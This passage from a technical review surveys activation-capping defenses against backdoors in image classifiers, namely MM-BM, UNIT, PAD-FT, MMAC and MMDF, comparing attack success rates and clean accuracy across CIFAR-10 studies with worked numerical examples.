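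A channel can respond strongly to a trigger without looking unusual on clean images, so the failures are consistent with the original observation. They show that even a real difference in peak activations may not be enough to identify which neurons to delete.

### The idea that backdoors use idle neurons

An older explanation is that backdoors use neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. These neurons may contribute little to the network's ordinary task, so training can make them respond to the trigger without affecting that task. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method based on this idea, deletes such neurons until accuracy falls too far, then trains the network further on clean images to restore accuracy.

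If the explanation is right, deleting these neurons should remove the backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' 2022 tests, however, Fine-Pruning lowered the average ASR for patch triggers with many source classes only from 99.9% to 89.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at 91.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor may not have its own set of neurons.

Later tests by other groups gave very different results. The table shows the ASR after Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10, with a single target class.

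| Trigger | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Zheng and colleagues, 2022 | Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | Lin and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 89.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| Blended pattern | 75.5% | 90.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Different trigger for each image | not tested | 16.1% | 82.2% | 0.04% |
| Clean images available to the defender | 5,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The number of clean images does not explain the pattern. Wang and colleagues used the most and had a high ASR for the patch, while Zheng and colleagues used the fewest and had a low one. The studies also differ in their exact triggers, training settings and number of deleted neurons, any of which could affect the result.

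Even the low figures are not good evidence for the idle-neuron explanation, because Fine-Pruning also retrains the network. For the patch trigger, Zheng and colleagues got an ASR of 2.2% from retraining alone, slightly lower than the 3.0% from Fine-Pruning. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the ASR was 1.5% after retraining alone and 57.1% after Fine-Pruning. The high figures are more informative because they show that in several models the backdoor survived after the defender deleted the least active neurons and retrained the rest.

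### Neurons that clean and triggered images share

One reason deletion can fail is that clean and triggered images may rely on some of the same neurons, which *UNIT* calls hybrid neurons. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the reflection trigger on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, gradually increasing the number of neurons that a 2023 pruning method deleted. Clean accuracy and ASR fell together, so they concluded that some neurons served both tasks and that no setting of the method could separate the two.

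The conclusion may apply only to the neurons this method selected. Zheng and colleagues attacked the same type of network on the same dataset with the same kind of trigger, also poisoning 10% of the training images. Their batch-normalization method reduced the ASR from 98.4% to 6.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.7%. The two groups trained their own models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a better way of choosing neurons can sometimes separate the tasks when another cannot.

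The deleted channels may have helped classify clean images even though deleting them reduced accuracy only slightly. Other channels may detect the same features and compensate. A neuron can therefore respond to both clean images and images with the trigger and still be safe to delete.

Lin and colleagues found another sign that clean and backdoor behavior share neurons. They trained backdoored networks to fail on clean images, separately trained them to fail on triggered images, and measured how much each neuron's weights changed. For all four attacks they illustrated, the neurons that changed most in one case also tended to change most in the other. They treat the neurons that change most as closely linked to the backdoor, but note that these may also contribute to clean accuracy, so their repair resets only some of the weights in each selected neuron.

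This correlation between the effects of two kinds of retraining is weaker evidence than deleting neurons and testing the network. Both kinds mainly changed the neurons' activations on triggered images, which could explain why they affected the same neurons even if those neurons contributed little to classifying clean images.

A cap can limit a shared neuron's response to the trigger while keeping its clean activations, which deletion would remove. For an idle neuron, a cap close to zero has nearly the same effect as deletion. Caps can therefore handle both types of neuron, and the defender does not need to know which type the backdoor uses. They have an advantage over deletion only when the trigger drives a shared neuron beyond its clean range.

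Wang and colleagues (2022) tested activation caps and Fine-Pruning on the same sets of CIFAR-10 models. For patch triggers with many source classes, caps fitted to 20 clean images per class left an average attack success rate of 1.8%, compared with 89.5% for Fine-Pruning. Clean accuracy was 90.6% with caps and 91.6% with Fine-Pruning. The low attack success rate with caps is causal evidence that these attacks needed activations above the caps.

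For the chessboard trigger, which raises activations only slightly above their clean values, the order reversed and Fine-Pruning did better than caps. Caps had almost no effect, while Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 52.4% with many source classes. The ASR after Fine-Pruning varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 45 points, so Fine-Pruning seems to have removed some of the backdoors and left others almost intact.

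## Setting the caps by tightening them until clean accuracy falls

Without triggered images for comparison, it is hard to tell where to set a cap. One practical approach is to lower the caps until accuracy on clean images starts to fall, and hope that this breaks the backdoor.

### One percentile for every neuron

The simplest rule clips the same share of clean activations at every neuron. The defender runs the clean images through the network, records each neuron's activations and sets that neuron's cap at, say, the 98th percentile. If a neuron has 1,000 recorded activations, the cap clips the largest 20.

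Cheng and colleagues tested a version that uses averages instead of counting:

cap = mean + z × standard deviation

They assume normally distributed activations and match z = 3 to the 98th percentile. In a normal distribution, z = 3 is close to the 99.9th percentile, and ReLU activations are far from normal because many of them are exactly zero. It is safer to treat z as a single setting that tightens or loosens all the caps together.

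The test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor called DFST, whose trigger is a sunlit look that a generative network gives to the whole image. Without caps, clean accuracy was above 92% and the ASR was 99.77%. At z = 3.5, clean accuracy was still about 90%, but the ASR was 20%. Lowering the ASR to 4% required z = 1.5, and clean accuracy fell to 40%. UNIT, which fits each cap separately, reached the same ASR with a clean accuracy of 91.6%.

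Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between neurons. Some neurons carry much of the backdoor and others carry none, but a uniform rule clips them all equally. It lowers accuracy by capping neurons that don't need it, and it sets the caps too high on neurons that clean images barely activate. The evidence comes from one attack on one network, though, and the rule may do better against simpler triggers.

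### How MM-BM shrinks the caps

MM-BM lets the caps differ in tightness. Let z₂ be the list of caps in layer 2, z₃ the list in layer 3, and so on up to the last hidden layer, L. The ideal caps solve this problem:

minimize ‖z₂‖ + ‖z₃‖ + … + ‖z_L‖

while clean accuracy with the caps stays at or above π

Here ‖z₂‖ is the square root of the sum of the list's squared entries. Wang and colleagues set the floor π to 0.95.

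Accuracy counts correct answers, so it changes in jumps, and gradient descent cannot use it directly. MM-BM minimizes a smooth substitute instead:

(average squared change in the clean images' logits) + λ × (‖z₂‖ + … + ‖z_L‖)

The first term compares the capped network's logits with those of the original network. The number λ determines how much weight the size of the caps gets. The procedure runs as follows:

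1. Set every cap so high that it clips nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest 100 as an example, or a value above the range that clean images produce.
2. Move all the caps one small step in the direction that lowers the combined loss.
3. Measure the capped network's accuracy on the clean images.
4. If accuracy meets the floor, multiply λ by a fixed factor greater than 1. Save the caps if they are the smallest so far that meet the floor.
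5. If accuracy is below the floor, divide λ by the same factor.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then install the saved caps.

(In step 4 the printed algorithm compares the starting caps with the saved ones, apparently a misprint for the current caps.)

A cap that clips no clean activation has no effect on the clean logits, so only the penalty acts on it and the cap falls. Once it starts to clip activations on clean images, their logits change, and the first term of the loss pushes the cap back up. The cap can fall almost to zero on a neuron that stays near zero on clean images, but it stays higher on a neuron whose high activations help to classify them.

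Wang and colleagues capped fewer layers in their experiments than the formula covers. They arbitrarily chose three close to the input, which on CIFAR-10 were the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers. These have 64, 64 and 128 filters in a standard ResNet-18, so with one cap per filter the defender fits only 256 numbers.

The CIFAR-10 classifiers label about 91% of test images correctly, so on newly collected images they would usually fall below the 0.95 accuracy floor even before any clipping. A defender with fresh images would do better to set the floor relative to the original network's accuracy.

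### Why MM-BM matches logits and not labels

The usual way to keep a classifier accurate is to minimize cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. The loss keeps falling even when the network already predicts the correct label, as long as that label's logit grows relative to the others.

Capping a neuron that has a negative weight for the "stop" logit raises that logit. With only 20 images per class, gradient descent could find caps that inflate the correct logits on those images without helping on new ones. The inflated logits would also add to the overconfidence that Wang and colleagues blame for the backdoor's large margin.

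Matching logits removes the incentive to choose caps that raise them. Suppose the original network gives a clean stop sign a stop logit of 5.0 and some set of caps raises it to 8.0. Cross-entropy would fall, but the squared change is 9, so MM-BM penalizes the increase. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why the method can work with few images. The matching term doesn't use labels, so the defender needs them only for the accuracy check.

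MM-BM preserves the original network's logits on clean images even where they are overconfident. To address this, the group's 2023 method, MMAC, limits margins.

### One cap through seven updates

This example uses invented numbers and follows the neuron from the traffic-sign classifier whose clean activations range up to 2.4, with all other caps held fixed. The neuron's cap starts at 4.0 and λ starts at 0.5. The accuracy floor is 95%, and each accuracy check doubles or halves λ. At each update, the penalty lowers the cap by λ, and the matching term raises it by an amount that depends on how much clean activation the cap clips.

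| Update | Upward push | Downward pull (λ) | New cap | Clean accuracy | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 97% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 97% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 88% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 94% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 96% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 93% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 96% | 1.0 |

The cap falls freely until update 3, when it drops far into the range of clean activations and clean accuracy falls. It then moves up and down around the point where the pressure to lower it balances the pressure to raise it. The caps of 3.5, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.9 all meet the accuracy floor, and the procedure keeps 1.8 because it is the lowest.

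In the original example, the yellow note raised this neuron's activation to 9.0. With a cap of 1.8, the speed-limit logit is 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44, below the stop logit of 5.0, so the network classifies the sign correctly.

The variant in which the trigger raises three neurons to 2.4 each is harder to stop. Caps of 2.5 have no effect on it. Caps of 1.8 on all three neurons reduce the speed-limit logit from 6.76 to 1.0 + 3 × 0.8 × 1.8 = 5.32, which is still above 5.0. Caps of 1.6 would reduce it to 4.84 and stop the attack, but in this example caps that low push accuracy below the floor. Tightening caps into the range of clean activations can therefore weaken a spread-out backdoor, but whether that stops the attack depends on how much accuracy the defender will give up.

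### MM-BM's results

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BM in 2022 on groups of CIFAR-10 classifiers, with one group for each combination of trigger and number of source classes. Three of the triggers were 3-by-3-pixel patches: one of random noise (the "BadNet" trigger), one of a single color, and one blended faintly into the image. The table gives average ASR and clean accuracy. Before clipping, clean accuracy was between 91.1% and 91.8% in every group.

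| Trigger | Source classes | ASR without caps | ASR, 20 images per class | Clean accuracy | ASR, 500 images per class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | one | 99.4% | 3.1% | 87.2% | 1.2% | 90.0% |
| Noise patch (BadNet) | many | 99.9% | 1.8% | 90.6% | 1.7% | 90.2% |
| Single-color patch | one | 97.8% | 12.2% | 89.8% | 1.2% | 90.5% |
| Single-color patch | many | 98.4% | 5.0% | 89.8% | 1.2% | 90.2% |
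| Blended patch | one | 96.4% | 10.8% | 88.7% | 2.3% | 89.6% |
| Blended patch | many | 96.9% | 9.9% | 90.8% | 2.3% | 89.9% |
| Single pixel | one | 91.1% | 7.8% | 87.4% | 2.4% | 90.1% |
| Single pixel | many | 91.3% | 9.0% | 88.3% | 2.4% | 89.7% |

Twenty images per class were enough to remove most of the backdoor from every group in the table. But for the single-color patch with one source class, the ASR of 12.2% had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so some of those networks kept a substantial part of the backdoor. Five hundred images per class, a tenth the size of the original training set, brought every ASR below 2.5%. Only the chessboard trigger, which the caps barely affected at 20 images per class, still had an ASR above 50%.

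Other repairs reduced clean accuracy more for similar results. Neural Attention Distillation, with 250 images per class, left an ASR of 1.7% to 8.8% on the triggers in the table, but clean accuracy fell to between 82.5% and 88.4%. MM-BM was also faster, averaging 25 seconds against 34.

To check why the caps worked, Wang and colleagues solved the same problem again using triggered images labeled with the target class. The resulting caps estimate how much activation the backdoor needs. For the noise patch, some filters in the first layer needed clearly higher activations than the clean-image caps allow. This is better evidence that backdoors rely on large activations than a comparison of average activations, because it measures what the attack requires, but it comes from one layer and one kind of local trigger.

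On other datasets, the results depended more on the trigger. Caps reduced the ASR of the noise patch from 99.8% to 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 97.8% to 1.3% on TinyImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by about one point or less. On German traffic signs, the ASR of the single-pixel trigger fell only from 99.2% to 26.8%.

Wang and colleagues also tried attacks that go beyond a fixed trigger and changed labels:

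| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | 96.5% | 8.7% | 91.0% | 86.7% |
| Input-aware: generates a new trigger for each image | 99.4% | 12.3% | 90.7% | 87.2% |
| Clean-label: poisons only target-class images | 94.1% | 1.8% | 88.7% | 86.1% |

The clean-label row is for the highest of four poisoning rates. The other three gave nearly the same ASR after clipping. Clipping reduced accuracy more and removed less of the backdoor when the triggers were warping or input-aware, which fits the idea that varied triggers produce less extreme activations.

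The MM-BD detector has trouble with all-to-all attacks, in which every class is the target of some other class, because there are no ordinary classes left for comparison. Caps don't depend on finding the target, and across ten all-to-all attacks with patch triggers, MM-BM left an average ASR of 1.7% and a clean accuracy of 89.3%.

Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) got less favorable results in *PAD-FT*, which tested the method as a baseline (under the detector's name, MM-BD) on CIFAR-10 networks of a slightly different design. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the ASR after the defense was 28.1% for a patch, 29.1% for a blended pattern and 20.2% for warping. With 5% poisoned, it was 11.3%, 10.1% and 13.3%, respectively. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 to 9.1 points across these six cases.

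The two sets of tests differ in architecture, triggers and training, and Xu and colleagues were comparing the method with their own. Even so, more poisoning made capping less effective for all three triggers in the re-test, and Wang and colleagues had poisoned only 1% to 2% of the images for the patch and single-pixel triggers. By the overfitting argument, more poisoning should make capping more effective, since more copies of a trigger should make it stand out more. One possible explanation is that heavy poisoning trains more neurons to respond to the trigger, so each needs less activation.

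### How UNIT tightens the caps

UNIT, from 2024, also lowers caps until accuracy begins to suffer, but uses a different loss and more data. The defender splits the clean images into two parts, four fifths for fitting the caps and one fifth for checking accuracy. Each cap starts at the neuron's mean clean activation plus four standard deviations. From there Cheng and colleagues minimize

cross-entropy of the capped network on the fitting images + α × (sum of all the caps)

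After each step, UNIT compares the capped network's accuracy on the held-out images with the original network's. If accuracy has fallen by more than the defender's limit, 2 percentage points by default, UNIT halves α so that the next step gives more weight to accuracy. Otherwise it doubles α so that the caps tighten faster. UNIT keeps the caps with the smallest total among those that stay within the limit. By default, α starts at 0.001 and the procedure runs for 50 steps.

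The loop is the one in the worked example, with α in the place of λ. The main differences are these:

| | MM-BM (2022) | UNIT (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting caps | Far above clean activations | Mean plus four standard deviations |
| Term that protects accuracy | Squared change in clean logits | Cross-entropy on the true labels |
| Penalty on the caps | Length of each layer's list of caps | Plain sum of all caps |
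| Accuracy check | At least 95% on the fitting images | At most 2 points lost on held-out images |
| Layers capped on CIFAR-10 | Three convolutional layers | All layers |
| Usual clean sample on CIFAR-10 | 200 images | 2,500 images |

Cross-entropy brings back the risk of overfitting that MM-BM tries to avoid. UNIT reduces this risk by checking its caps on held-out images, so caps that only help on the fitting images will not pass. Its larger sample also makes such caps harder to find. MM-BM has no separate check and relies on its logit-matching term to limit overfitting.

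The two penalties also lower the caps differently. In MM-BM, the downward pull on a cap is λ times the cap's value divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of caps in its layer, so the pull weakens as the cap shrinks. For a layer with only two caps, 4 and 3, the length is 5 and the pulls are 0.8λ and 0.6λ. In UNIT, the pull is α for every cap, however small, so it can more easily drive a cap to zero, which amounts to deleting the neuron.

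It is unclear how far UNIT's caps move from their starting values. Cheng and colleagues use the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, and a single Adam update is rarely much larger than the learning rate. If a step means one update, 50 steps can move a cap by only about 0.05, so the final caps depend largely on the rule that sets their starting values. If a step means a full pass through the fitting images in small batches, the caps could move further.

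### UNIT's results

Cheng and colleagues compared UNIT with seven other defenses against 14 attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Every defense had the same 5% of the clean training data. The table gives averages over the 14 attacks, except for the last column, which gives each defense's highest ASR on any single attack.

| Defense | What it does | Clean accuracy | ASR | Worst ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
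| None | | 94.3% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 90.6% | 28.4% | 74.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | Deletes inactive neurons, then fine-tunes | 89.7% | 20.2% | 84.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 90.9% | 12.9% | 53.0% |
| ANP | Deletes neurons sensitive to small weight changes | 91.0% | 27.3% | 93.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger and trains against it | 91.4% | 18.8% | 97.9% |
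| I-BAU | Alternates between finding harmful patterns and unlearning them | 90.0% | 24.4% | 87.9% |
| SEAM | Trains on random labels, then restores the true ones | 91.5% | 8.1% | 24.2% |
| UNIT | Caps activations | 91.8% | 3.2% | 15.0% |

UNIT had the lowest attack success rate on 10 of the 14 attacks. Many of the margins were small, such as 1.03% against 1.12% for Neural Cleanse on input-aware triggers, and the comparison reports one figure per attack with no measure of spread. UNIT's advantage is mostly that it avoided severe failures. Neural Cleanse beat UNIT on the basic patch trigger but did almost nothing against a reflection trigger (93.3%) or a faint striped pattern (97.9%), where UNIT's rates were 6.6% and 1.7%. Against warping, five of the seven other defenses did slightly better than UNIT's 2.4%.

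UNIT was least effective against Adap-Blend, an attack that trains the network to produce similar internal activations for triggered and clean images. It reduced Adap-Blend's attack success rate from 82.8% to 15.0%. In later tests, two recent clean-label attacks also resisted UNIT, and Cheng and colleagues leave defending against them to future work.

Cheng and colleagues did not directly compare their capping method with MM-BM, the other capping method. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues in 2022 reported recovered accuracy.

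The loss in test accuracy only roughly matches the budget. Against a backdoor that the attacker builds around a few strongly activated neurons, a budget of 2 points lowered test accuracy by 2.35 points and left an ASR of 2.17%. A budget of 10 points lowered it by 10.5 points and left an ASR of 1.12%. Even a budget of 0.01 points reduced the ASR to 4.01%, with an accuracy loss of 0.65 points. Each of the 500 held-out images is worth 0.2 points, so a budget of 0.01 points means that the capped network must classify at least as many of them correctly as the original did.

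#### Which layers, and what to do above the cap

Cheng and colleagues reran UNIT on six of the attacks with caps on only some layers. Caps on the first two layers reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 3.2% and 5.3% for two patch-like triggers, but left it at 75% to 79% for the other four. Caps on the last two layers reduced it to 8.0% for the reflection trigger and 7.2% for an image filter, but left it at 34.8% for DFST and 57.8% for Adap-Blend. With caps on all layers, the ASR was between 0.8% and 15.0%.

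MM-BM capped three layers close to the input. Early layers can detect the noise, single-color and blended patches used as triggers in its main tests. MM-BM's weaker results on input-aware triggers might improve with caps on more layers, but the published tests don't show this.

On the same six attacks, the average ASR was 5.6% with clipping and 15.2% with rejection, which sets any activation above the bound to zero. (The published comparison gives 3.2% for clipping, but that is its average over all 14 attacks.) Clean accuracy was also slightly higher with clipping. When a clean image drives a neuron just past its bound, clipping removes only the small excess, while rejection removes the whole activation.

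#### Other networks and activation functions

UNIT reduced the ASR from about 100% to near zero in most cases across four image datasets and six network designs. Cheng and colleagues also tested it on a vision transformer, which uses attention layers instead of convolutions. They fine-tuned the model on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and capped each attention layer. The ASR fell from 100% to 5.78%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.44% to 95.21%.

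A test with different activation functions bears more directly on the premise that backdoors rely on large activations. Sigmoid keeps every activation between 0 and 1, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1, so a trigger cannot push a neuron to an extreme value. UNIT still cut the ASR of a patch trigger from 99.8% to 5.3% with sigmoid and from almost 100% to 6.0% with tanh. With six functions that have no upper limit, including ReLU, the ASR was at most 1.6%. Caps therefore work best where activations can grow freely, but they can also stop a backdoor where activations are bounded and can be large only relative to what clean images produce at the same neuron.

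UNIT was also less sensitive to the poisoning rate than MM-BM in the re-test. For a patch trigger, its ASR stayed near 1% as Cheng and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the ASR was 1.4% after UNIT and 99.8% after Fine-Pruning.

### How many clean images the defender needs

After MM-BM, the attack success rate (ASR) for most triggers was considerably lower with 500 images per class than with 20, but the first few images helped most. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of images per class for three triggers, ten already gave fairly low ASRs, and 50 clearly lowered them further, especially for the single-color patch.

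Cheng and colleagues varied UNIT's sample across all 14 attacks:

| Share of the training set | Images | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR for Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 94.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.9% | 3.0% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 91.8% | 3.2% | 15.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 89.4% | 5.9% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 87.6% | 8.4% | 58.6% |

The attacks respond differently, which the average doesn't show. With 50 images, the ASR stayed below 4% for most attacks, but Adap-Blend and an image-filter attack (21.6% ASR) regained much of their effect. Doubling the sample from 5% to 10% made little difference.

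Small samples reduce clean accuracy more consistently than they weaken the defense. With 50 images, clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points on average, more than three times the 2-point budget. This is partly because the images are split into fitting and held-out sets. If the usual proportions hold, only 10 images remain for the accuracy check, so each one counts for 10 points. The check cannot reliably detect a loss of 3 or 5 points, so caps that damage the network can pass it.

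Cheng and colleagues take their images from the training set, and a network usually classifies those more accurately than new ones. A held-out check on training images may therefore underestimate the accuracy lost on test images, which would explain why the average drop with the default sample was 2.5 points, above the budget of 2.

### Two variants that use the training data

MM-BM and UNIT need images that the defender knows are clean. PAD-FT instead tries to pick clean images out of the poisoned training set. Xu and colleagues calculate the backdoored network's loss on every training image and keep those with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in total. They fit caps to these images with MM-BM's loss, then retrain only the last layer of the capped network.

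The selection step could let in poisoned images, because a backdoored network is also very confident about triggered images. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, about half the images labeled as the target class carry the trigger. If many of them were selected, the caps would be fitted to their activations too and end up too high. In practice, the caps did about as well as those of MM-BM in the same tests, with an average ASR on CIFAR-10 of 18.6%, compared with 18.7% for MM-BM. In a test with the patch trigger, larger selections eventually lowered clean accuracy and raised the ASR, and Xu and colleagues think this happened because more poisoned images were selected.

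Retraining the last layer reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 8.1%. On CIFAR-100, where the caps alone had already brought the ASR below 1%, retraining only lowered accuracy, by 3 to 12 points. PAD-FT also needs the training set, so a post-training defender cannot use it.

Xu, Gu and Sakurai, in *Efficient Activation Clipping for Backdoor Defense in Image Classification*, return to the simplest rule, setting each cap at the neuron's mean activation plus a multiple of its standard deviation, with no optimization. The paper is a work in progress from October 2024 and has not been peer reviewed. It is unclear about when clipping is applied, since the abstract describes clipping during training but the method section presents a repair to a trained network.

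The tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The rule left an ASR of 1.1% for a patch trigger and 9.8% for both a blended pattern and warping. MM-BM left 1.1%, 11.7% and 10.1%, with slightly lower clean accuracy each time. The uniform rule therefore did as well as fitted caps on these three older attacks, which suggests that its poor result against DFST may be due more to the difficulty of advanced triggers than to a general weakness of uniform rules.

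The rule is weaker if the defender calculates the averages on poisoned data. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's clean activations have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and triggered images drive it to 9.0. A cap three standard deviations above the clean mean would be 2.5. If 1% of the training images carry the trigger, the mean and standard deviation rise and the cap becomes 3.9, which still clips most of the triggered activation. If 10% carry it, the cap becomes 9.1 and clips nothing. The published test covers only the 1% case.

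## Setting the caps by limiting the classifier's margin

MM-BM and UNIT both look for the smallest caps that don't reduce clean accuracy too much. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified backdoors by the unusually large margin of the target class, and in 2023 they redesigned their repair method to use that margin too. The new method, MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping), chooses caps that lower the largest margins the network can produce. They presented it at an IEEE workshop on machine learning for signal processing in September 2024.

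### Why the group changed its objective

The 2022 paper measured margins to detect backdoors, but its repair method, MM-BM, does not compute them. It penalizes the size of the caps, which lowers the margins as a side effect. Wang and colleagues call this surprising in their 2023 paper on overfitting. If a large margin is a sign of overfitting, the natural remedy is to reduce the margin.

The size of a cap is also a poor guide to how much a neuron can affect the logits. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, every logit stays the same, but the neuron's activations and the cap it needs become ten times larger. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repairs, makes a related objection that MM-BM's penalty does not adjust for the different scales of activations in different layers. A margin is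 measured in logits, so this kind of rescaling does not change it.

A margin penalty also differs from MM-BM in how strongly it lowers each cap. Suppose three neurons have the same cap. The first feeds the speed-limit logit with a weight of 0.8, the second feeds it with a weight of 0.1, and the third adds equally to every logit. MM-BM pushes all three caps down equally. If an input drives all three neurons to their caps, lowering each cap by 1 reduces the speed-limit margin by 0.8, 0.1 and 0 respectively. A margin penalty therefore pushes the first cap down most strongly and the third not at all.

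### How MMAC sets the caps

MMAC keeps the first half of MM-BM's loss, which matches the logits on clean images, and replaces the second half:

(average squared change in the clean images' logits) + λ × (average of the largest margins found)

Write f_c(x) for the original network's logit for class c and g_c(x) for the same logit with the caps in place. With N clean images, K classes and J searches per class, the loss is

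(1/NK) Σ [g_c(x) − f_c(x)]² + (λ/KJ) Σ M_cj

The first sum runs over the clean images and classes, and the second over the classes and searches. M_cj is the margin that search j found for class c:

M_cj = max over x of [g_c(x) − highest g_k(x) among the other classes k]

The search covers every possible image, not just realistic ones. It computes margins on the capped network, so they change whenever the caps do. The procedure therefore has to alternate between running the search and updating the caps.

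1. Give every cap a starting value. Wang and colleagues start all of them at 1 and mention the largest clean activation as an alternative.
2. For each class, generate images of random pixels and change the pixels step by step to raise that class's margin in the capped network. On CIFAR-10, 50 searches for each of ten classes produce 500 artificial images.
3. Hold these images fixed and move the caps one small step in the direction that lowers the combined loss.
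4. Measure the capped network's accuracy on the clean images, and raise or lower λ as MM-BM does, depending on whether accuracy meets the floor π.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and go back to step 2 every few rounds to search for new images.
6. Stop when the loss changes by less than 0.0001 between rounds, or after 300 rounds.

The repeated searches are necessary because caps that reduce one image's margin may leave another image with a margin almost as large. MMAC uses all 50 results per class for the same reason, whereas the MM-BD detector keeps only the largest. If the model has a backdoor, some of the high-margin images for the target class should activate the neurons that the trigger uses, and lowering these images' margins lowers those neurons' caps. The defender doesn't need to know the target class because the penalty covers every class.

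As in MM-BM, λ weights the penalty against the matching term, and the floor π is 0.95. But MMAC applies the floor only to clean images that the original network classifies correctly, so every network meets it before clipping, which MM-BM does not guarantee. If λ grows until the capped network misclassifies 5% of those images, a classifier with 91.4% accuracy should drop to roughly 86.8%.

MM-BM's search takes about 25 seconds for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and MMAC's takes about 274. Both take much less time than training a network. On a ResNet-32, the same group timed MMAC at 261 seconds and ordinary training at 1,518.

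### MMDF: running both networks on each input

A capped network can also help to recognize triggered inputs. MMDF (maximum-margin defense framework) keeps the original network and runs each input through both. It takes the class that the original network predicts and calculates how much of that class's margin disappears when the caps are on:

S = (margin in the original network) − (margin of the same class in the capped network)

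The caps should change little on an ordinary image, so S should be near zero. They should remove much of the target's lead on a triggered image, which makes S large. The defender fits a normal distribution to the values of S for the clean images. The p-value of a new input is the probability that this distribution gives an S at least as high. MMDF flags the input if p is below 0.005, which means S is more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the clean mean.

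If MMDF flags an input, the defender can refuse to classify it or assign the class that the capped network scores highest, excluding the original network's label. Otherwise, the defender keeps the original network's label.

The exclusion matters when the caps weaken a backdoor without stopping it. In the earlier traffic-sign example, a trigger raised three neurons to 2.4 each, and caps of 1.8 were too high to stop the backdoor. The original network gives the triggered stop sign a speed-limit logit of 6.76 and a stop logit of 5.0, a margin of 1.76 for speed limit. Capping lowers the speed-limit logit to 5.32 and leaves the stop logit at 5.0, so the margin falls to 0.32 but the label is still wrong.

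Suppose that S has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on clean images. For the triggered sign, S = 1.76 − 0.32 = 1.44, which is 3.35 standard deviations above the mean, so p is about 0.0004. MMDF flags the sign and rules out "speed limit". If the capped network's warning logit is 1.2, the remaining class with the highest logit is "stop", the correct class.

Two more invented inputs, with the same clean distribution, show how the method can go wrong.

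| Input | Margin, original | Margin, capped | S | p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with the trigger | 1.76 | 0.32 | 1.44 | 0.0004 | Flagged, and the label becomes "stop" (right) |
| Unusual clean speed-limit sign | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.001 | Flagged, and the true label is ruled out (wrong) |
| Stop sign on which the trigger barely wins | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | Not flagged, and the label stays "speed limit" (wrong) |

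In the second row, both networks classified the image correctly. Excluding the original label turns every false alarm on a correctly classified image into an error. In the third row, the capped network on its own would not have output the attacker's label, but S is too small to trigger the alarm.

The overfitting paper describes a slightly different rule that would catch the third case, because it also flags any input on which the two networks disagree. The published results fit the simpler rule better. Against input-aware triggers, MMDF had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than MMAC, 3.4% versus 1.7%, which would be hard to explain if every disagreement were flagged.

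S separates clean images from triggered ones best when the trigger is a visible patch. Wang and colleagues plotted S for 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images per attack. The two groups were clearly separated for the ordinary patch attack and for a clean-label attack that also uses a patch, but they overlapped for the other attacks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In the 2023 comparison, each capping method used 50 clean images per class. The fine-tuning methods used more, with 500 for Neural Cleanse, 200 for Neural Attention Distillation and 100 for I-BAU. The table shows the average ASR, with the spread across attacked models after the ± sign. It omits the chessboard trigger, for which MMDF was the only capping method with a low ASR.

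| Defense | Patch | Blended patch | Warping | Input-aware | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 ± 0.8 | 95.1 ± 7.8 | 96.3 ± 1.9 | 94.3 ± 3.5 | 94.1 ± 5.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 28.1 ± 19.4 | 71.0 ± 36.9 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 86.1 ± 11.7 | 20.7 ± 13.8 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 5.5 ± 2.9 | 1.9 ± 0.7 | 18.0 ± 14.5 | 6.0 ± 7.4 | 10.5 ± 9.2 |
| I-BAU | 2.5 ± 3.7 | 6.6 ± 8.8 | 4.6 ± 5.6 | 1.6 ± 1.1 | 35.6 ± 21.9 |
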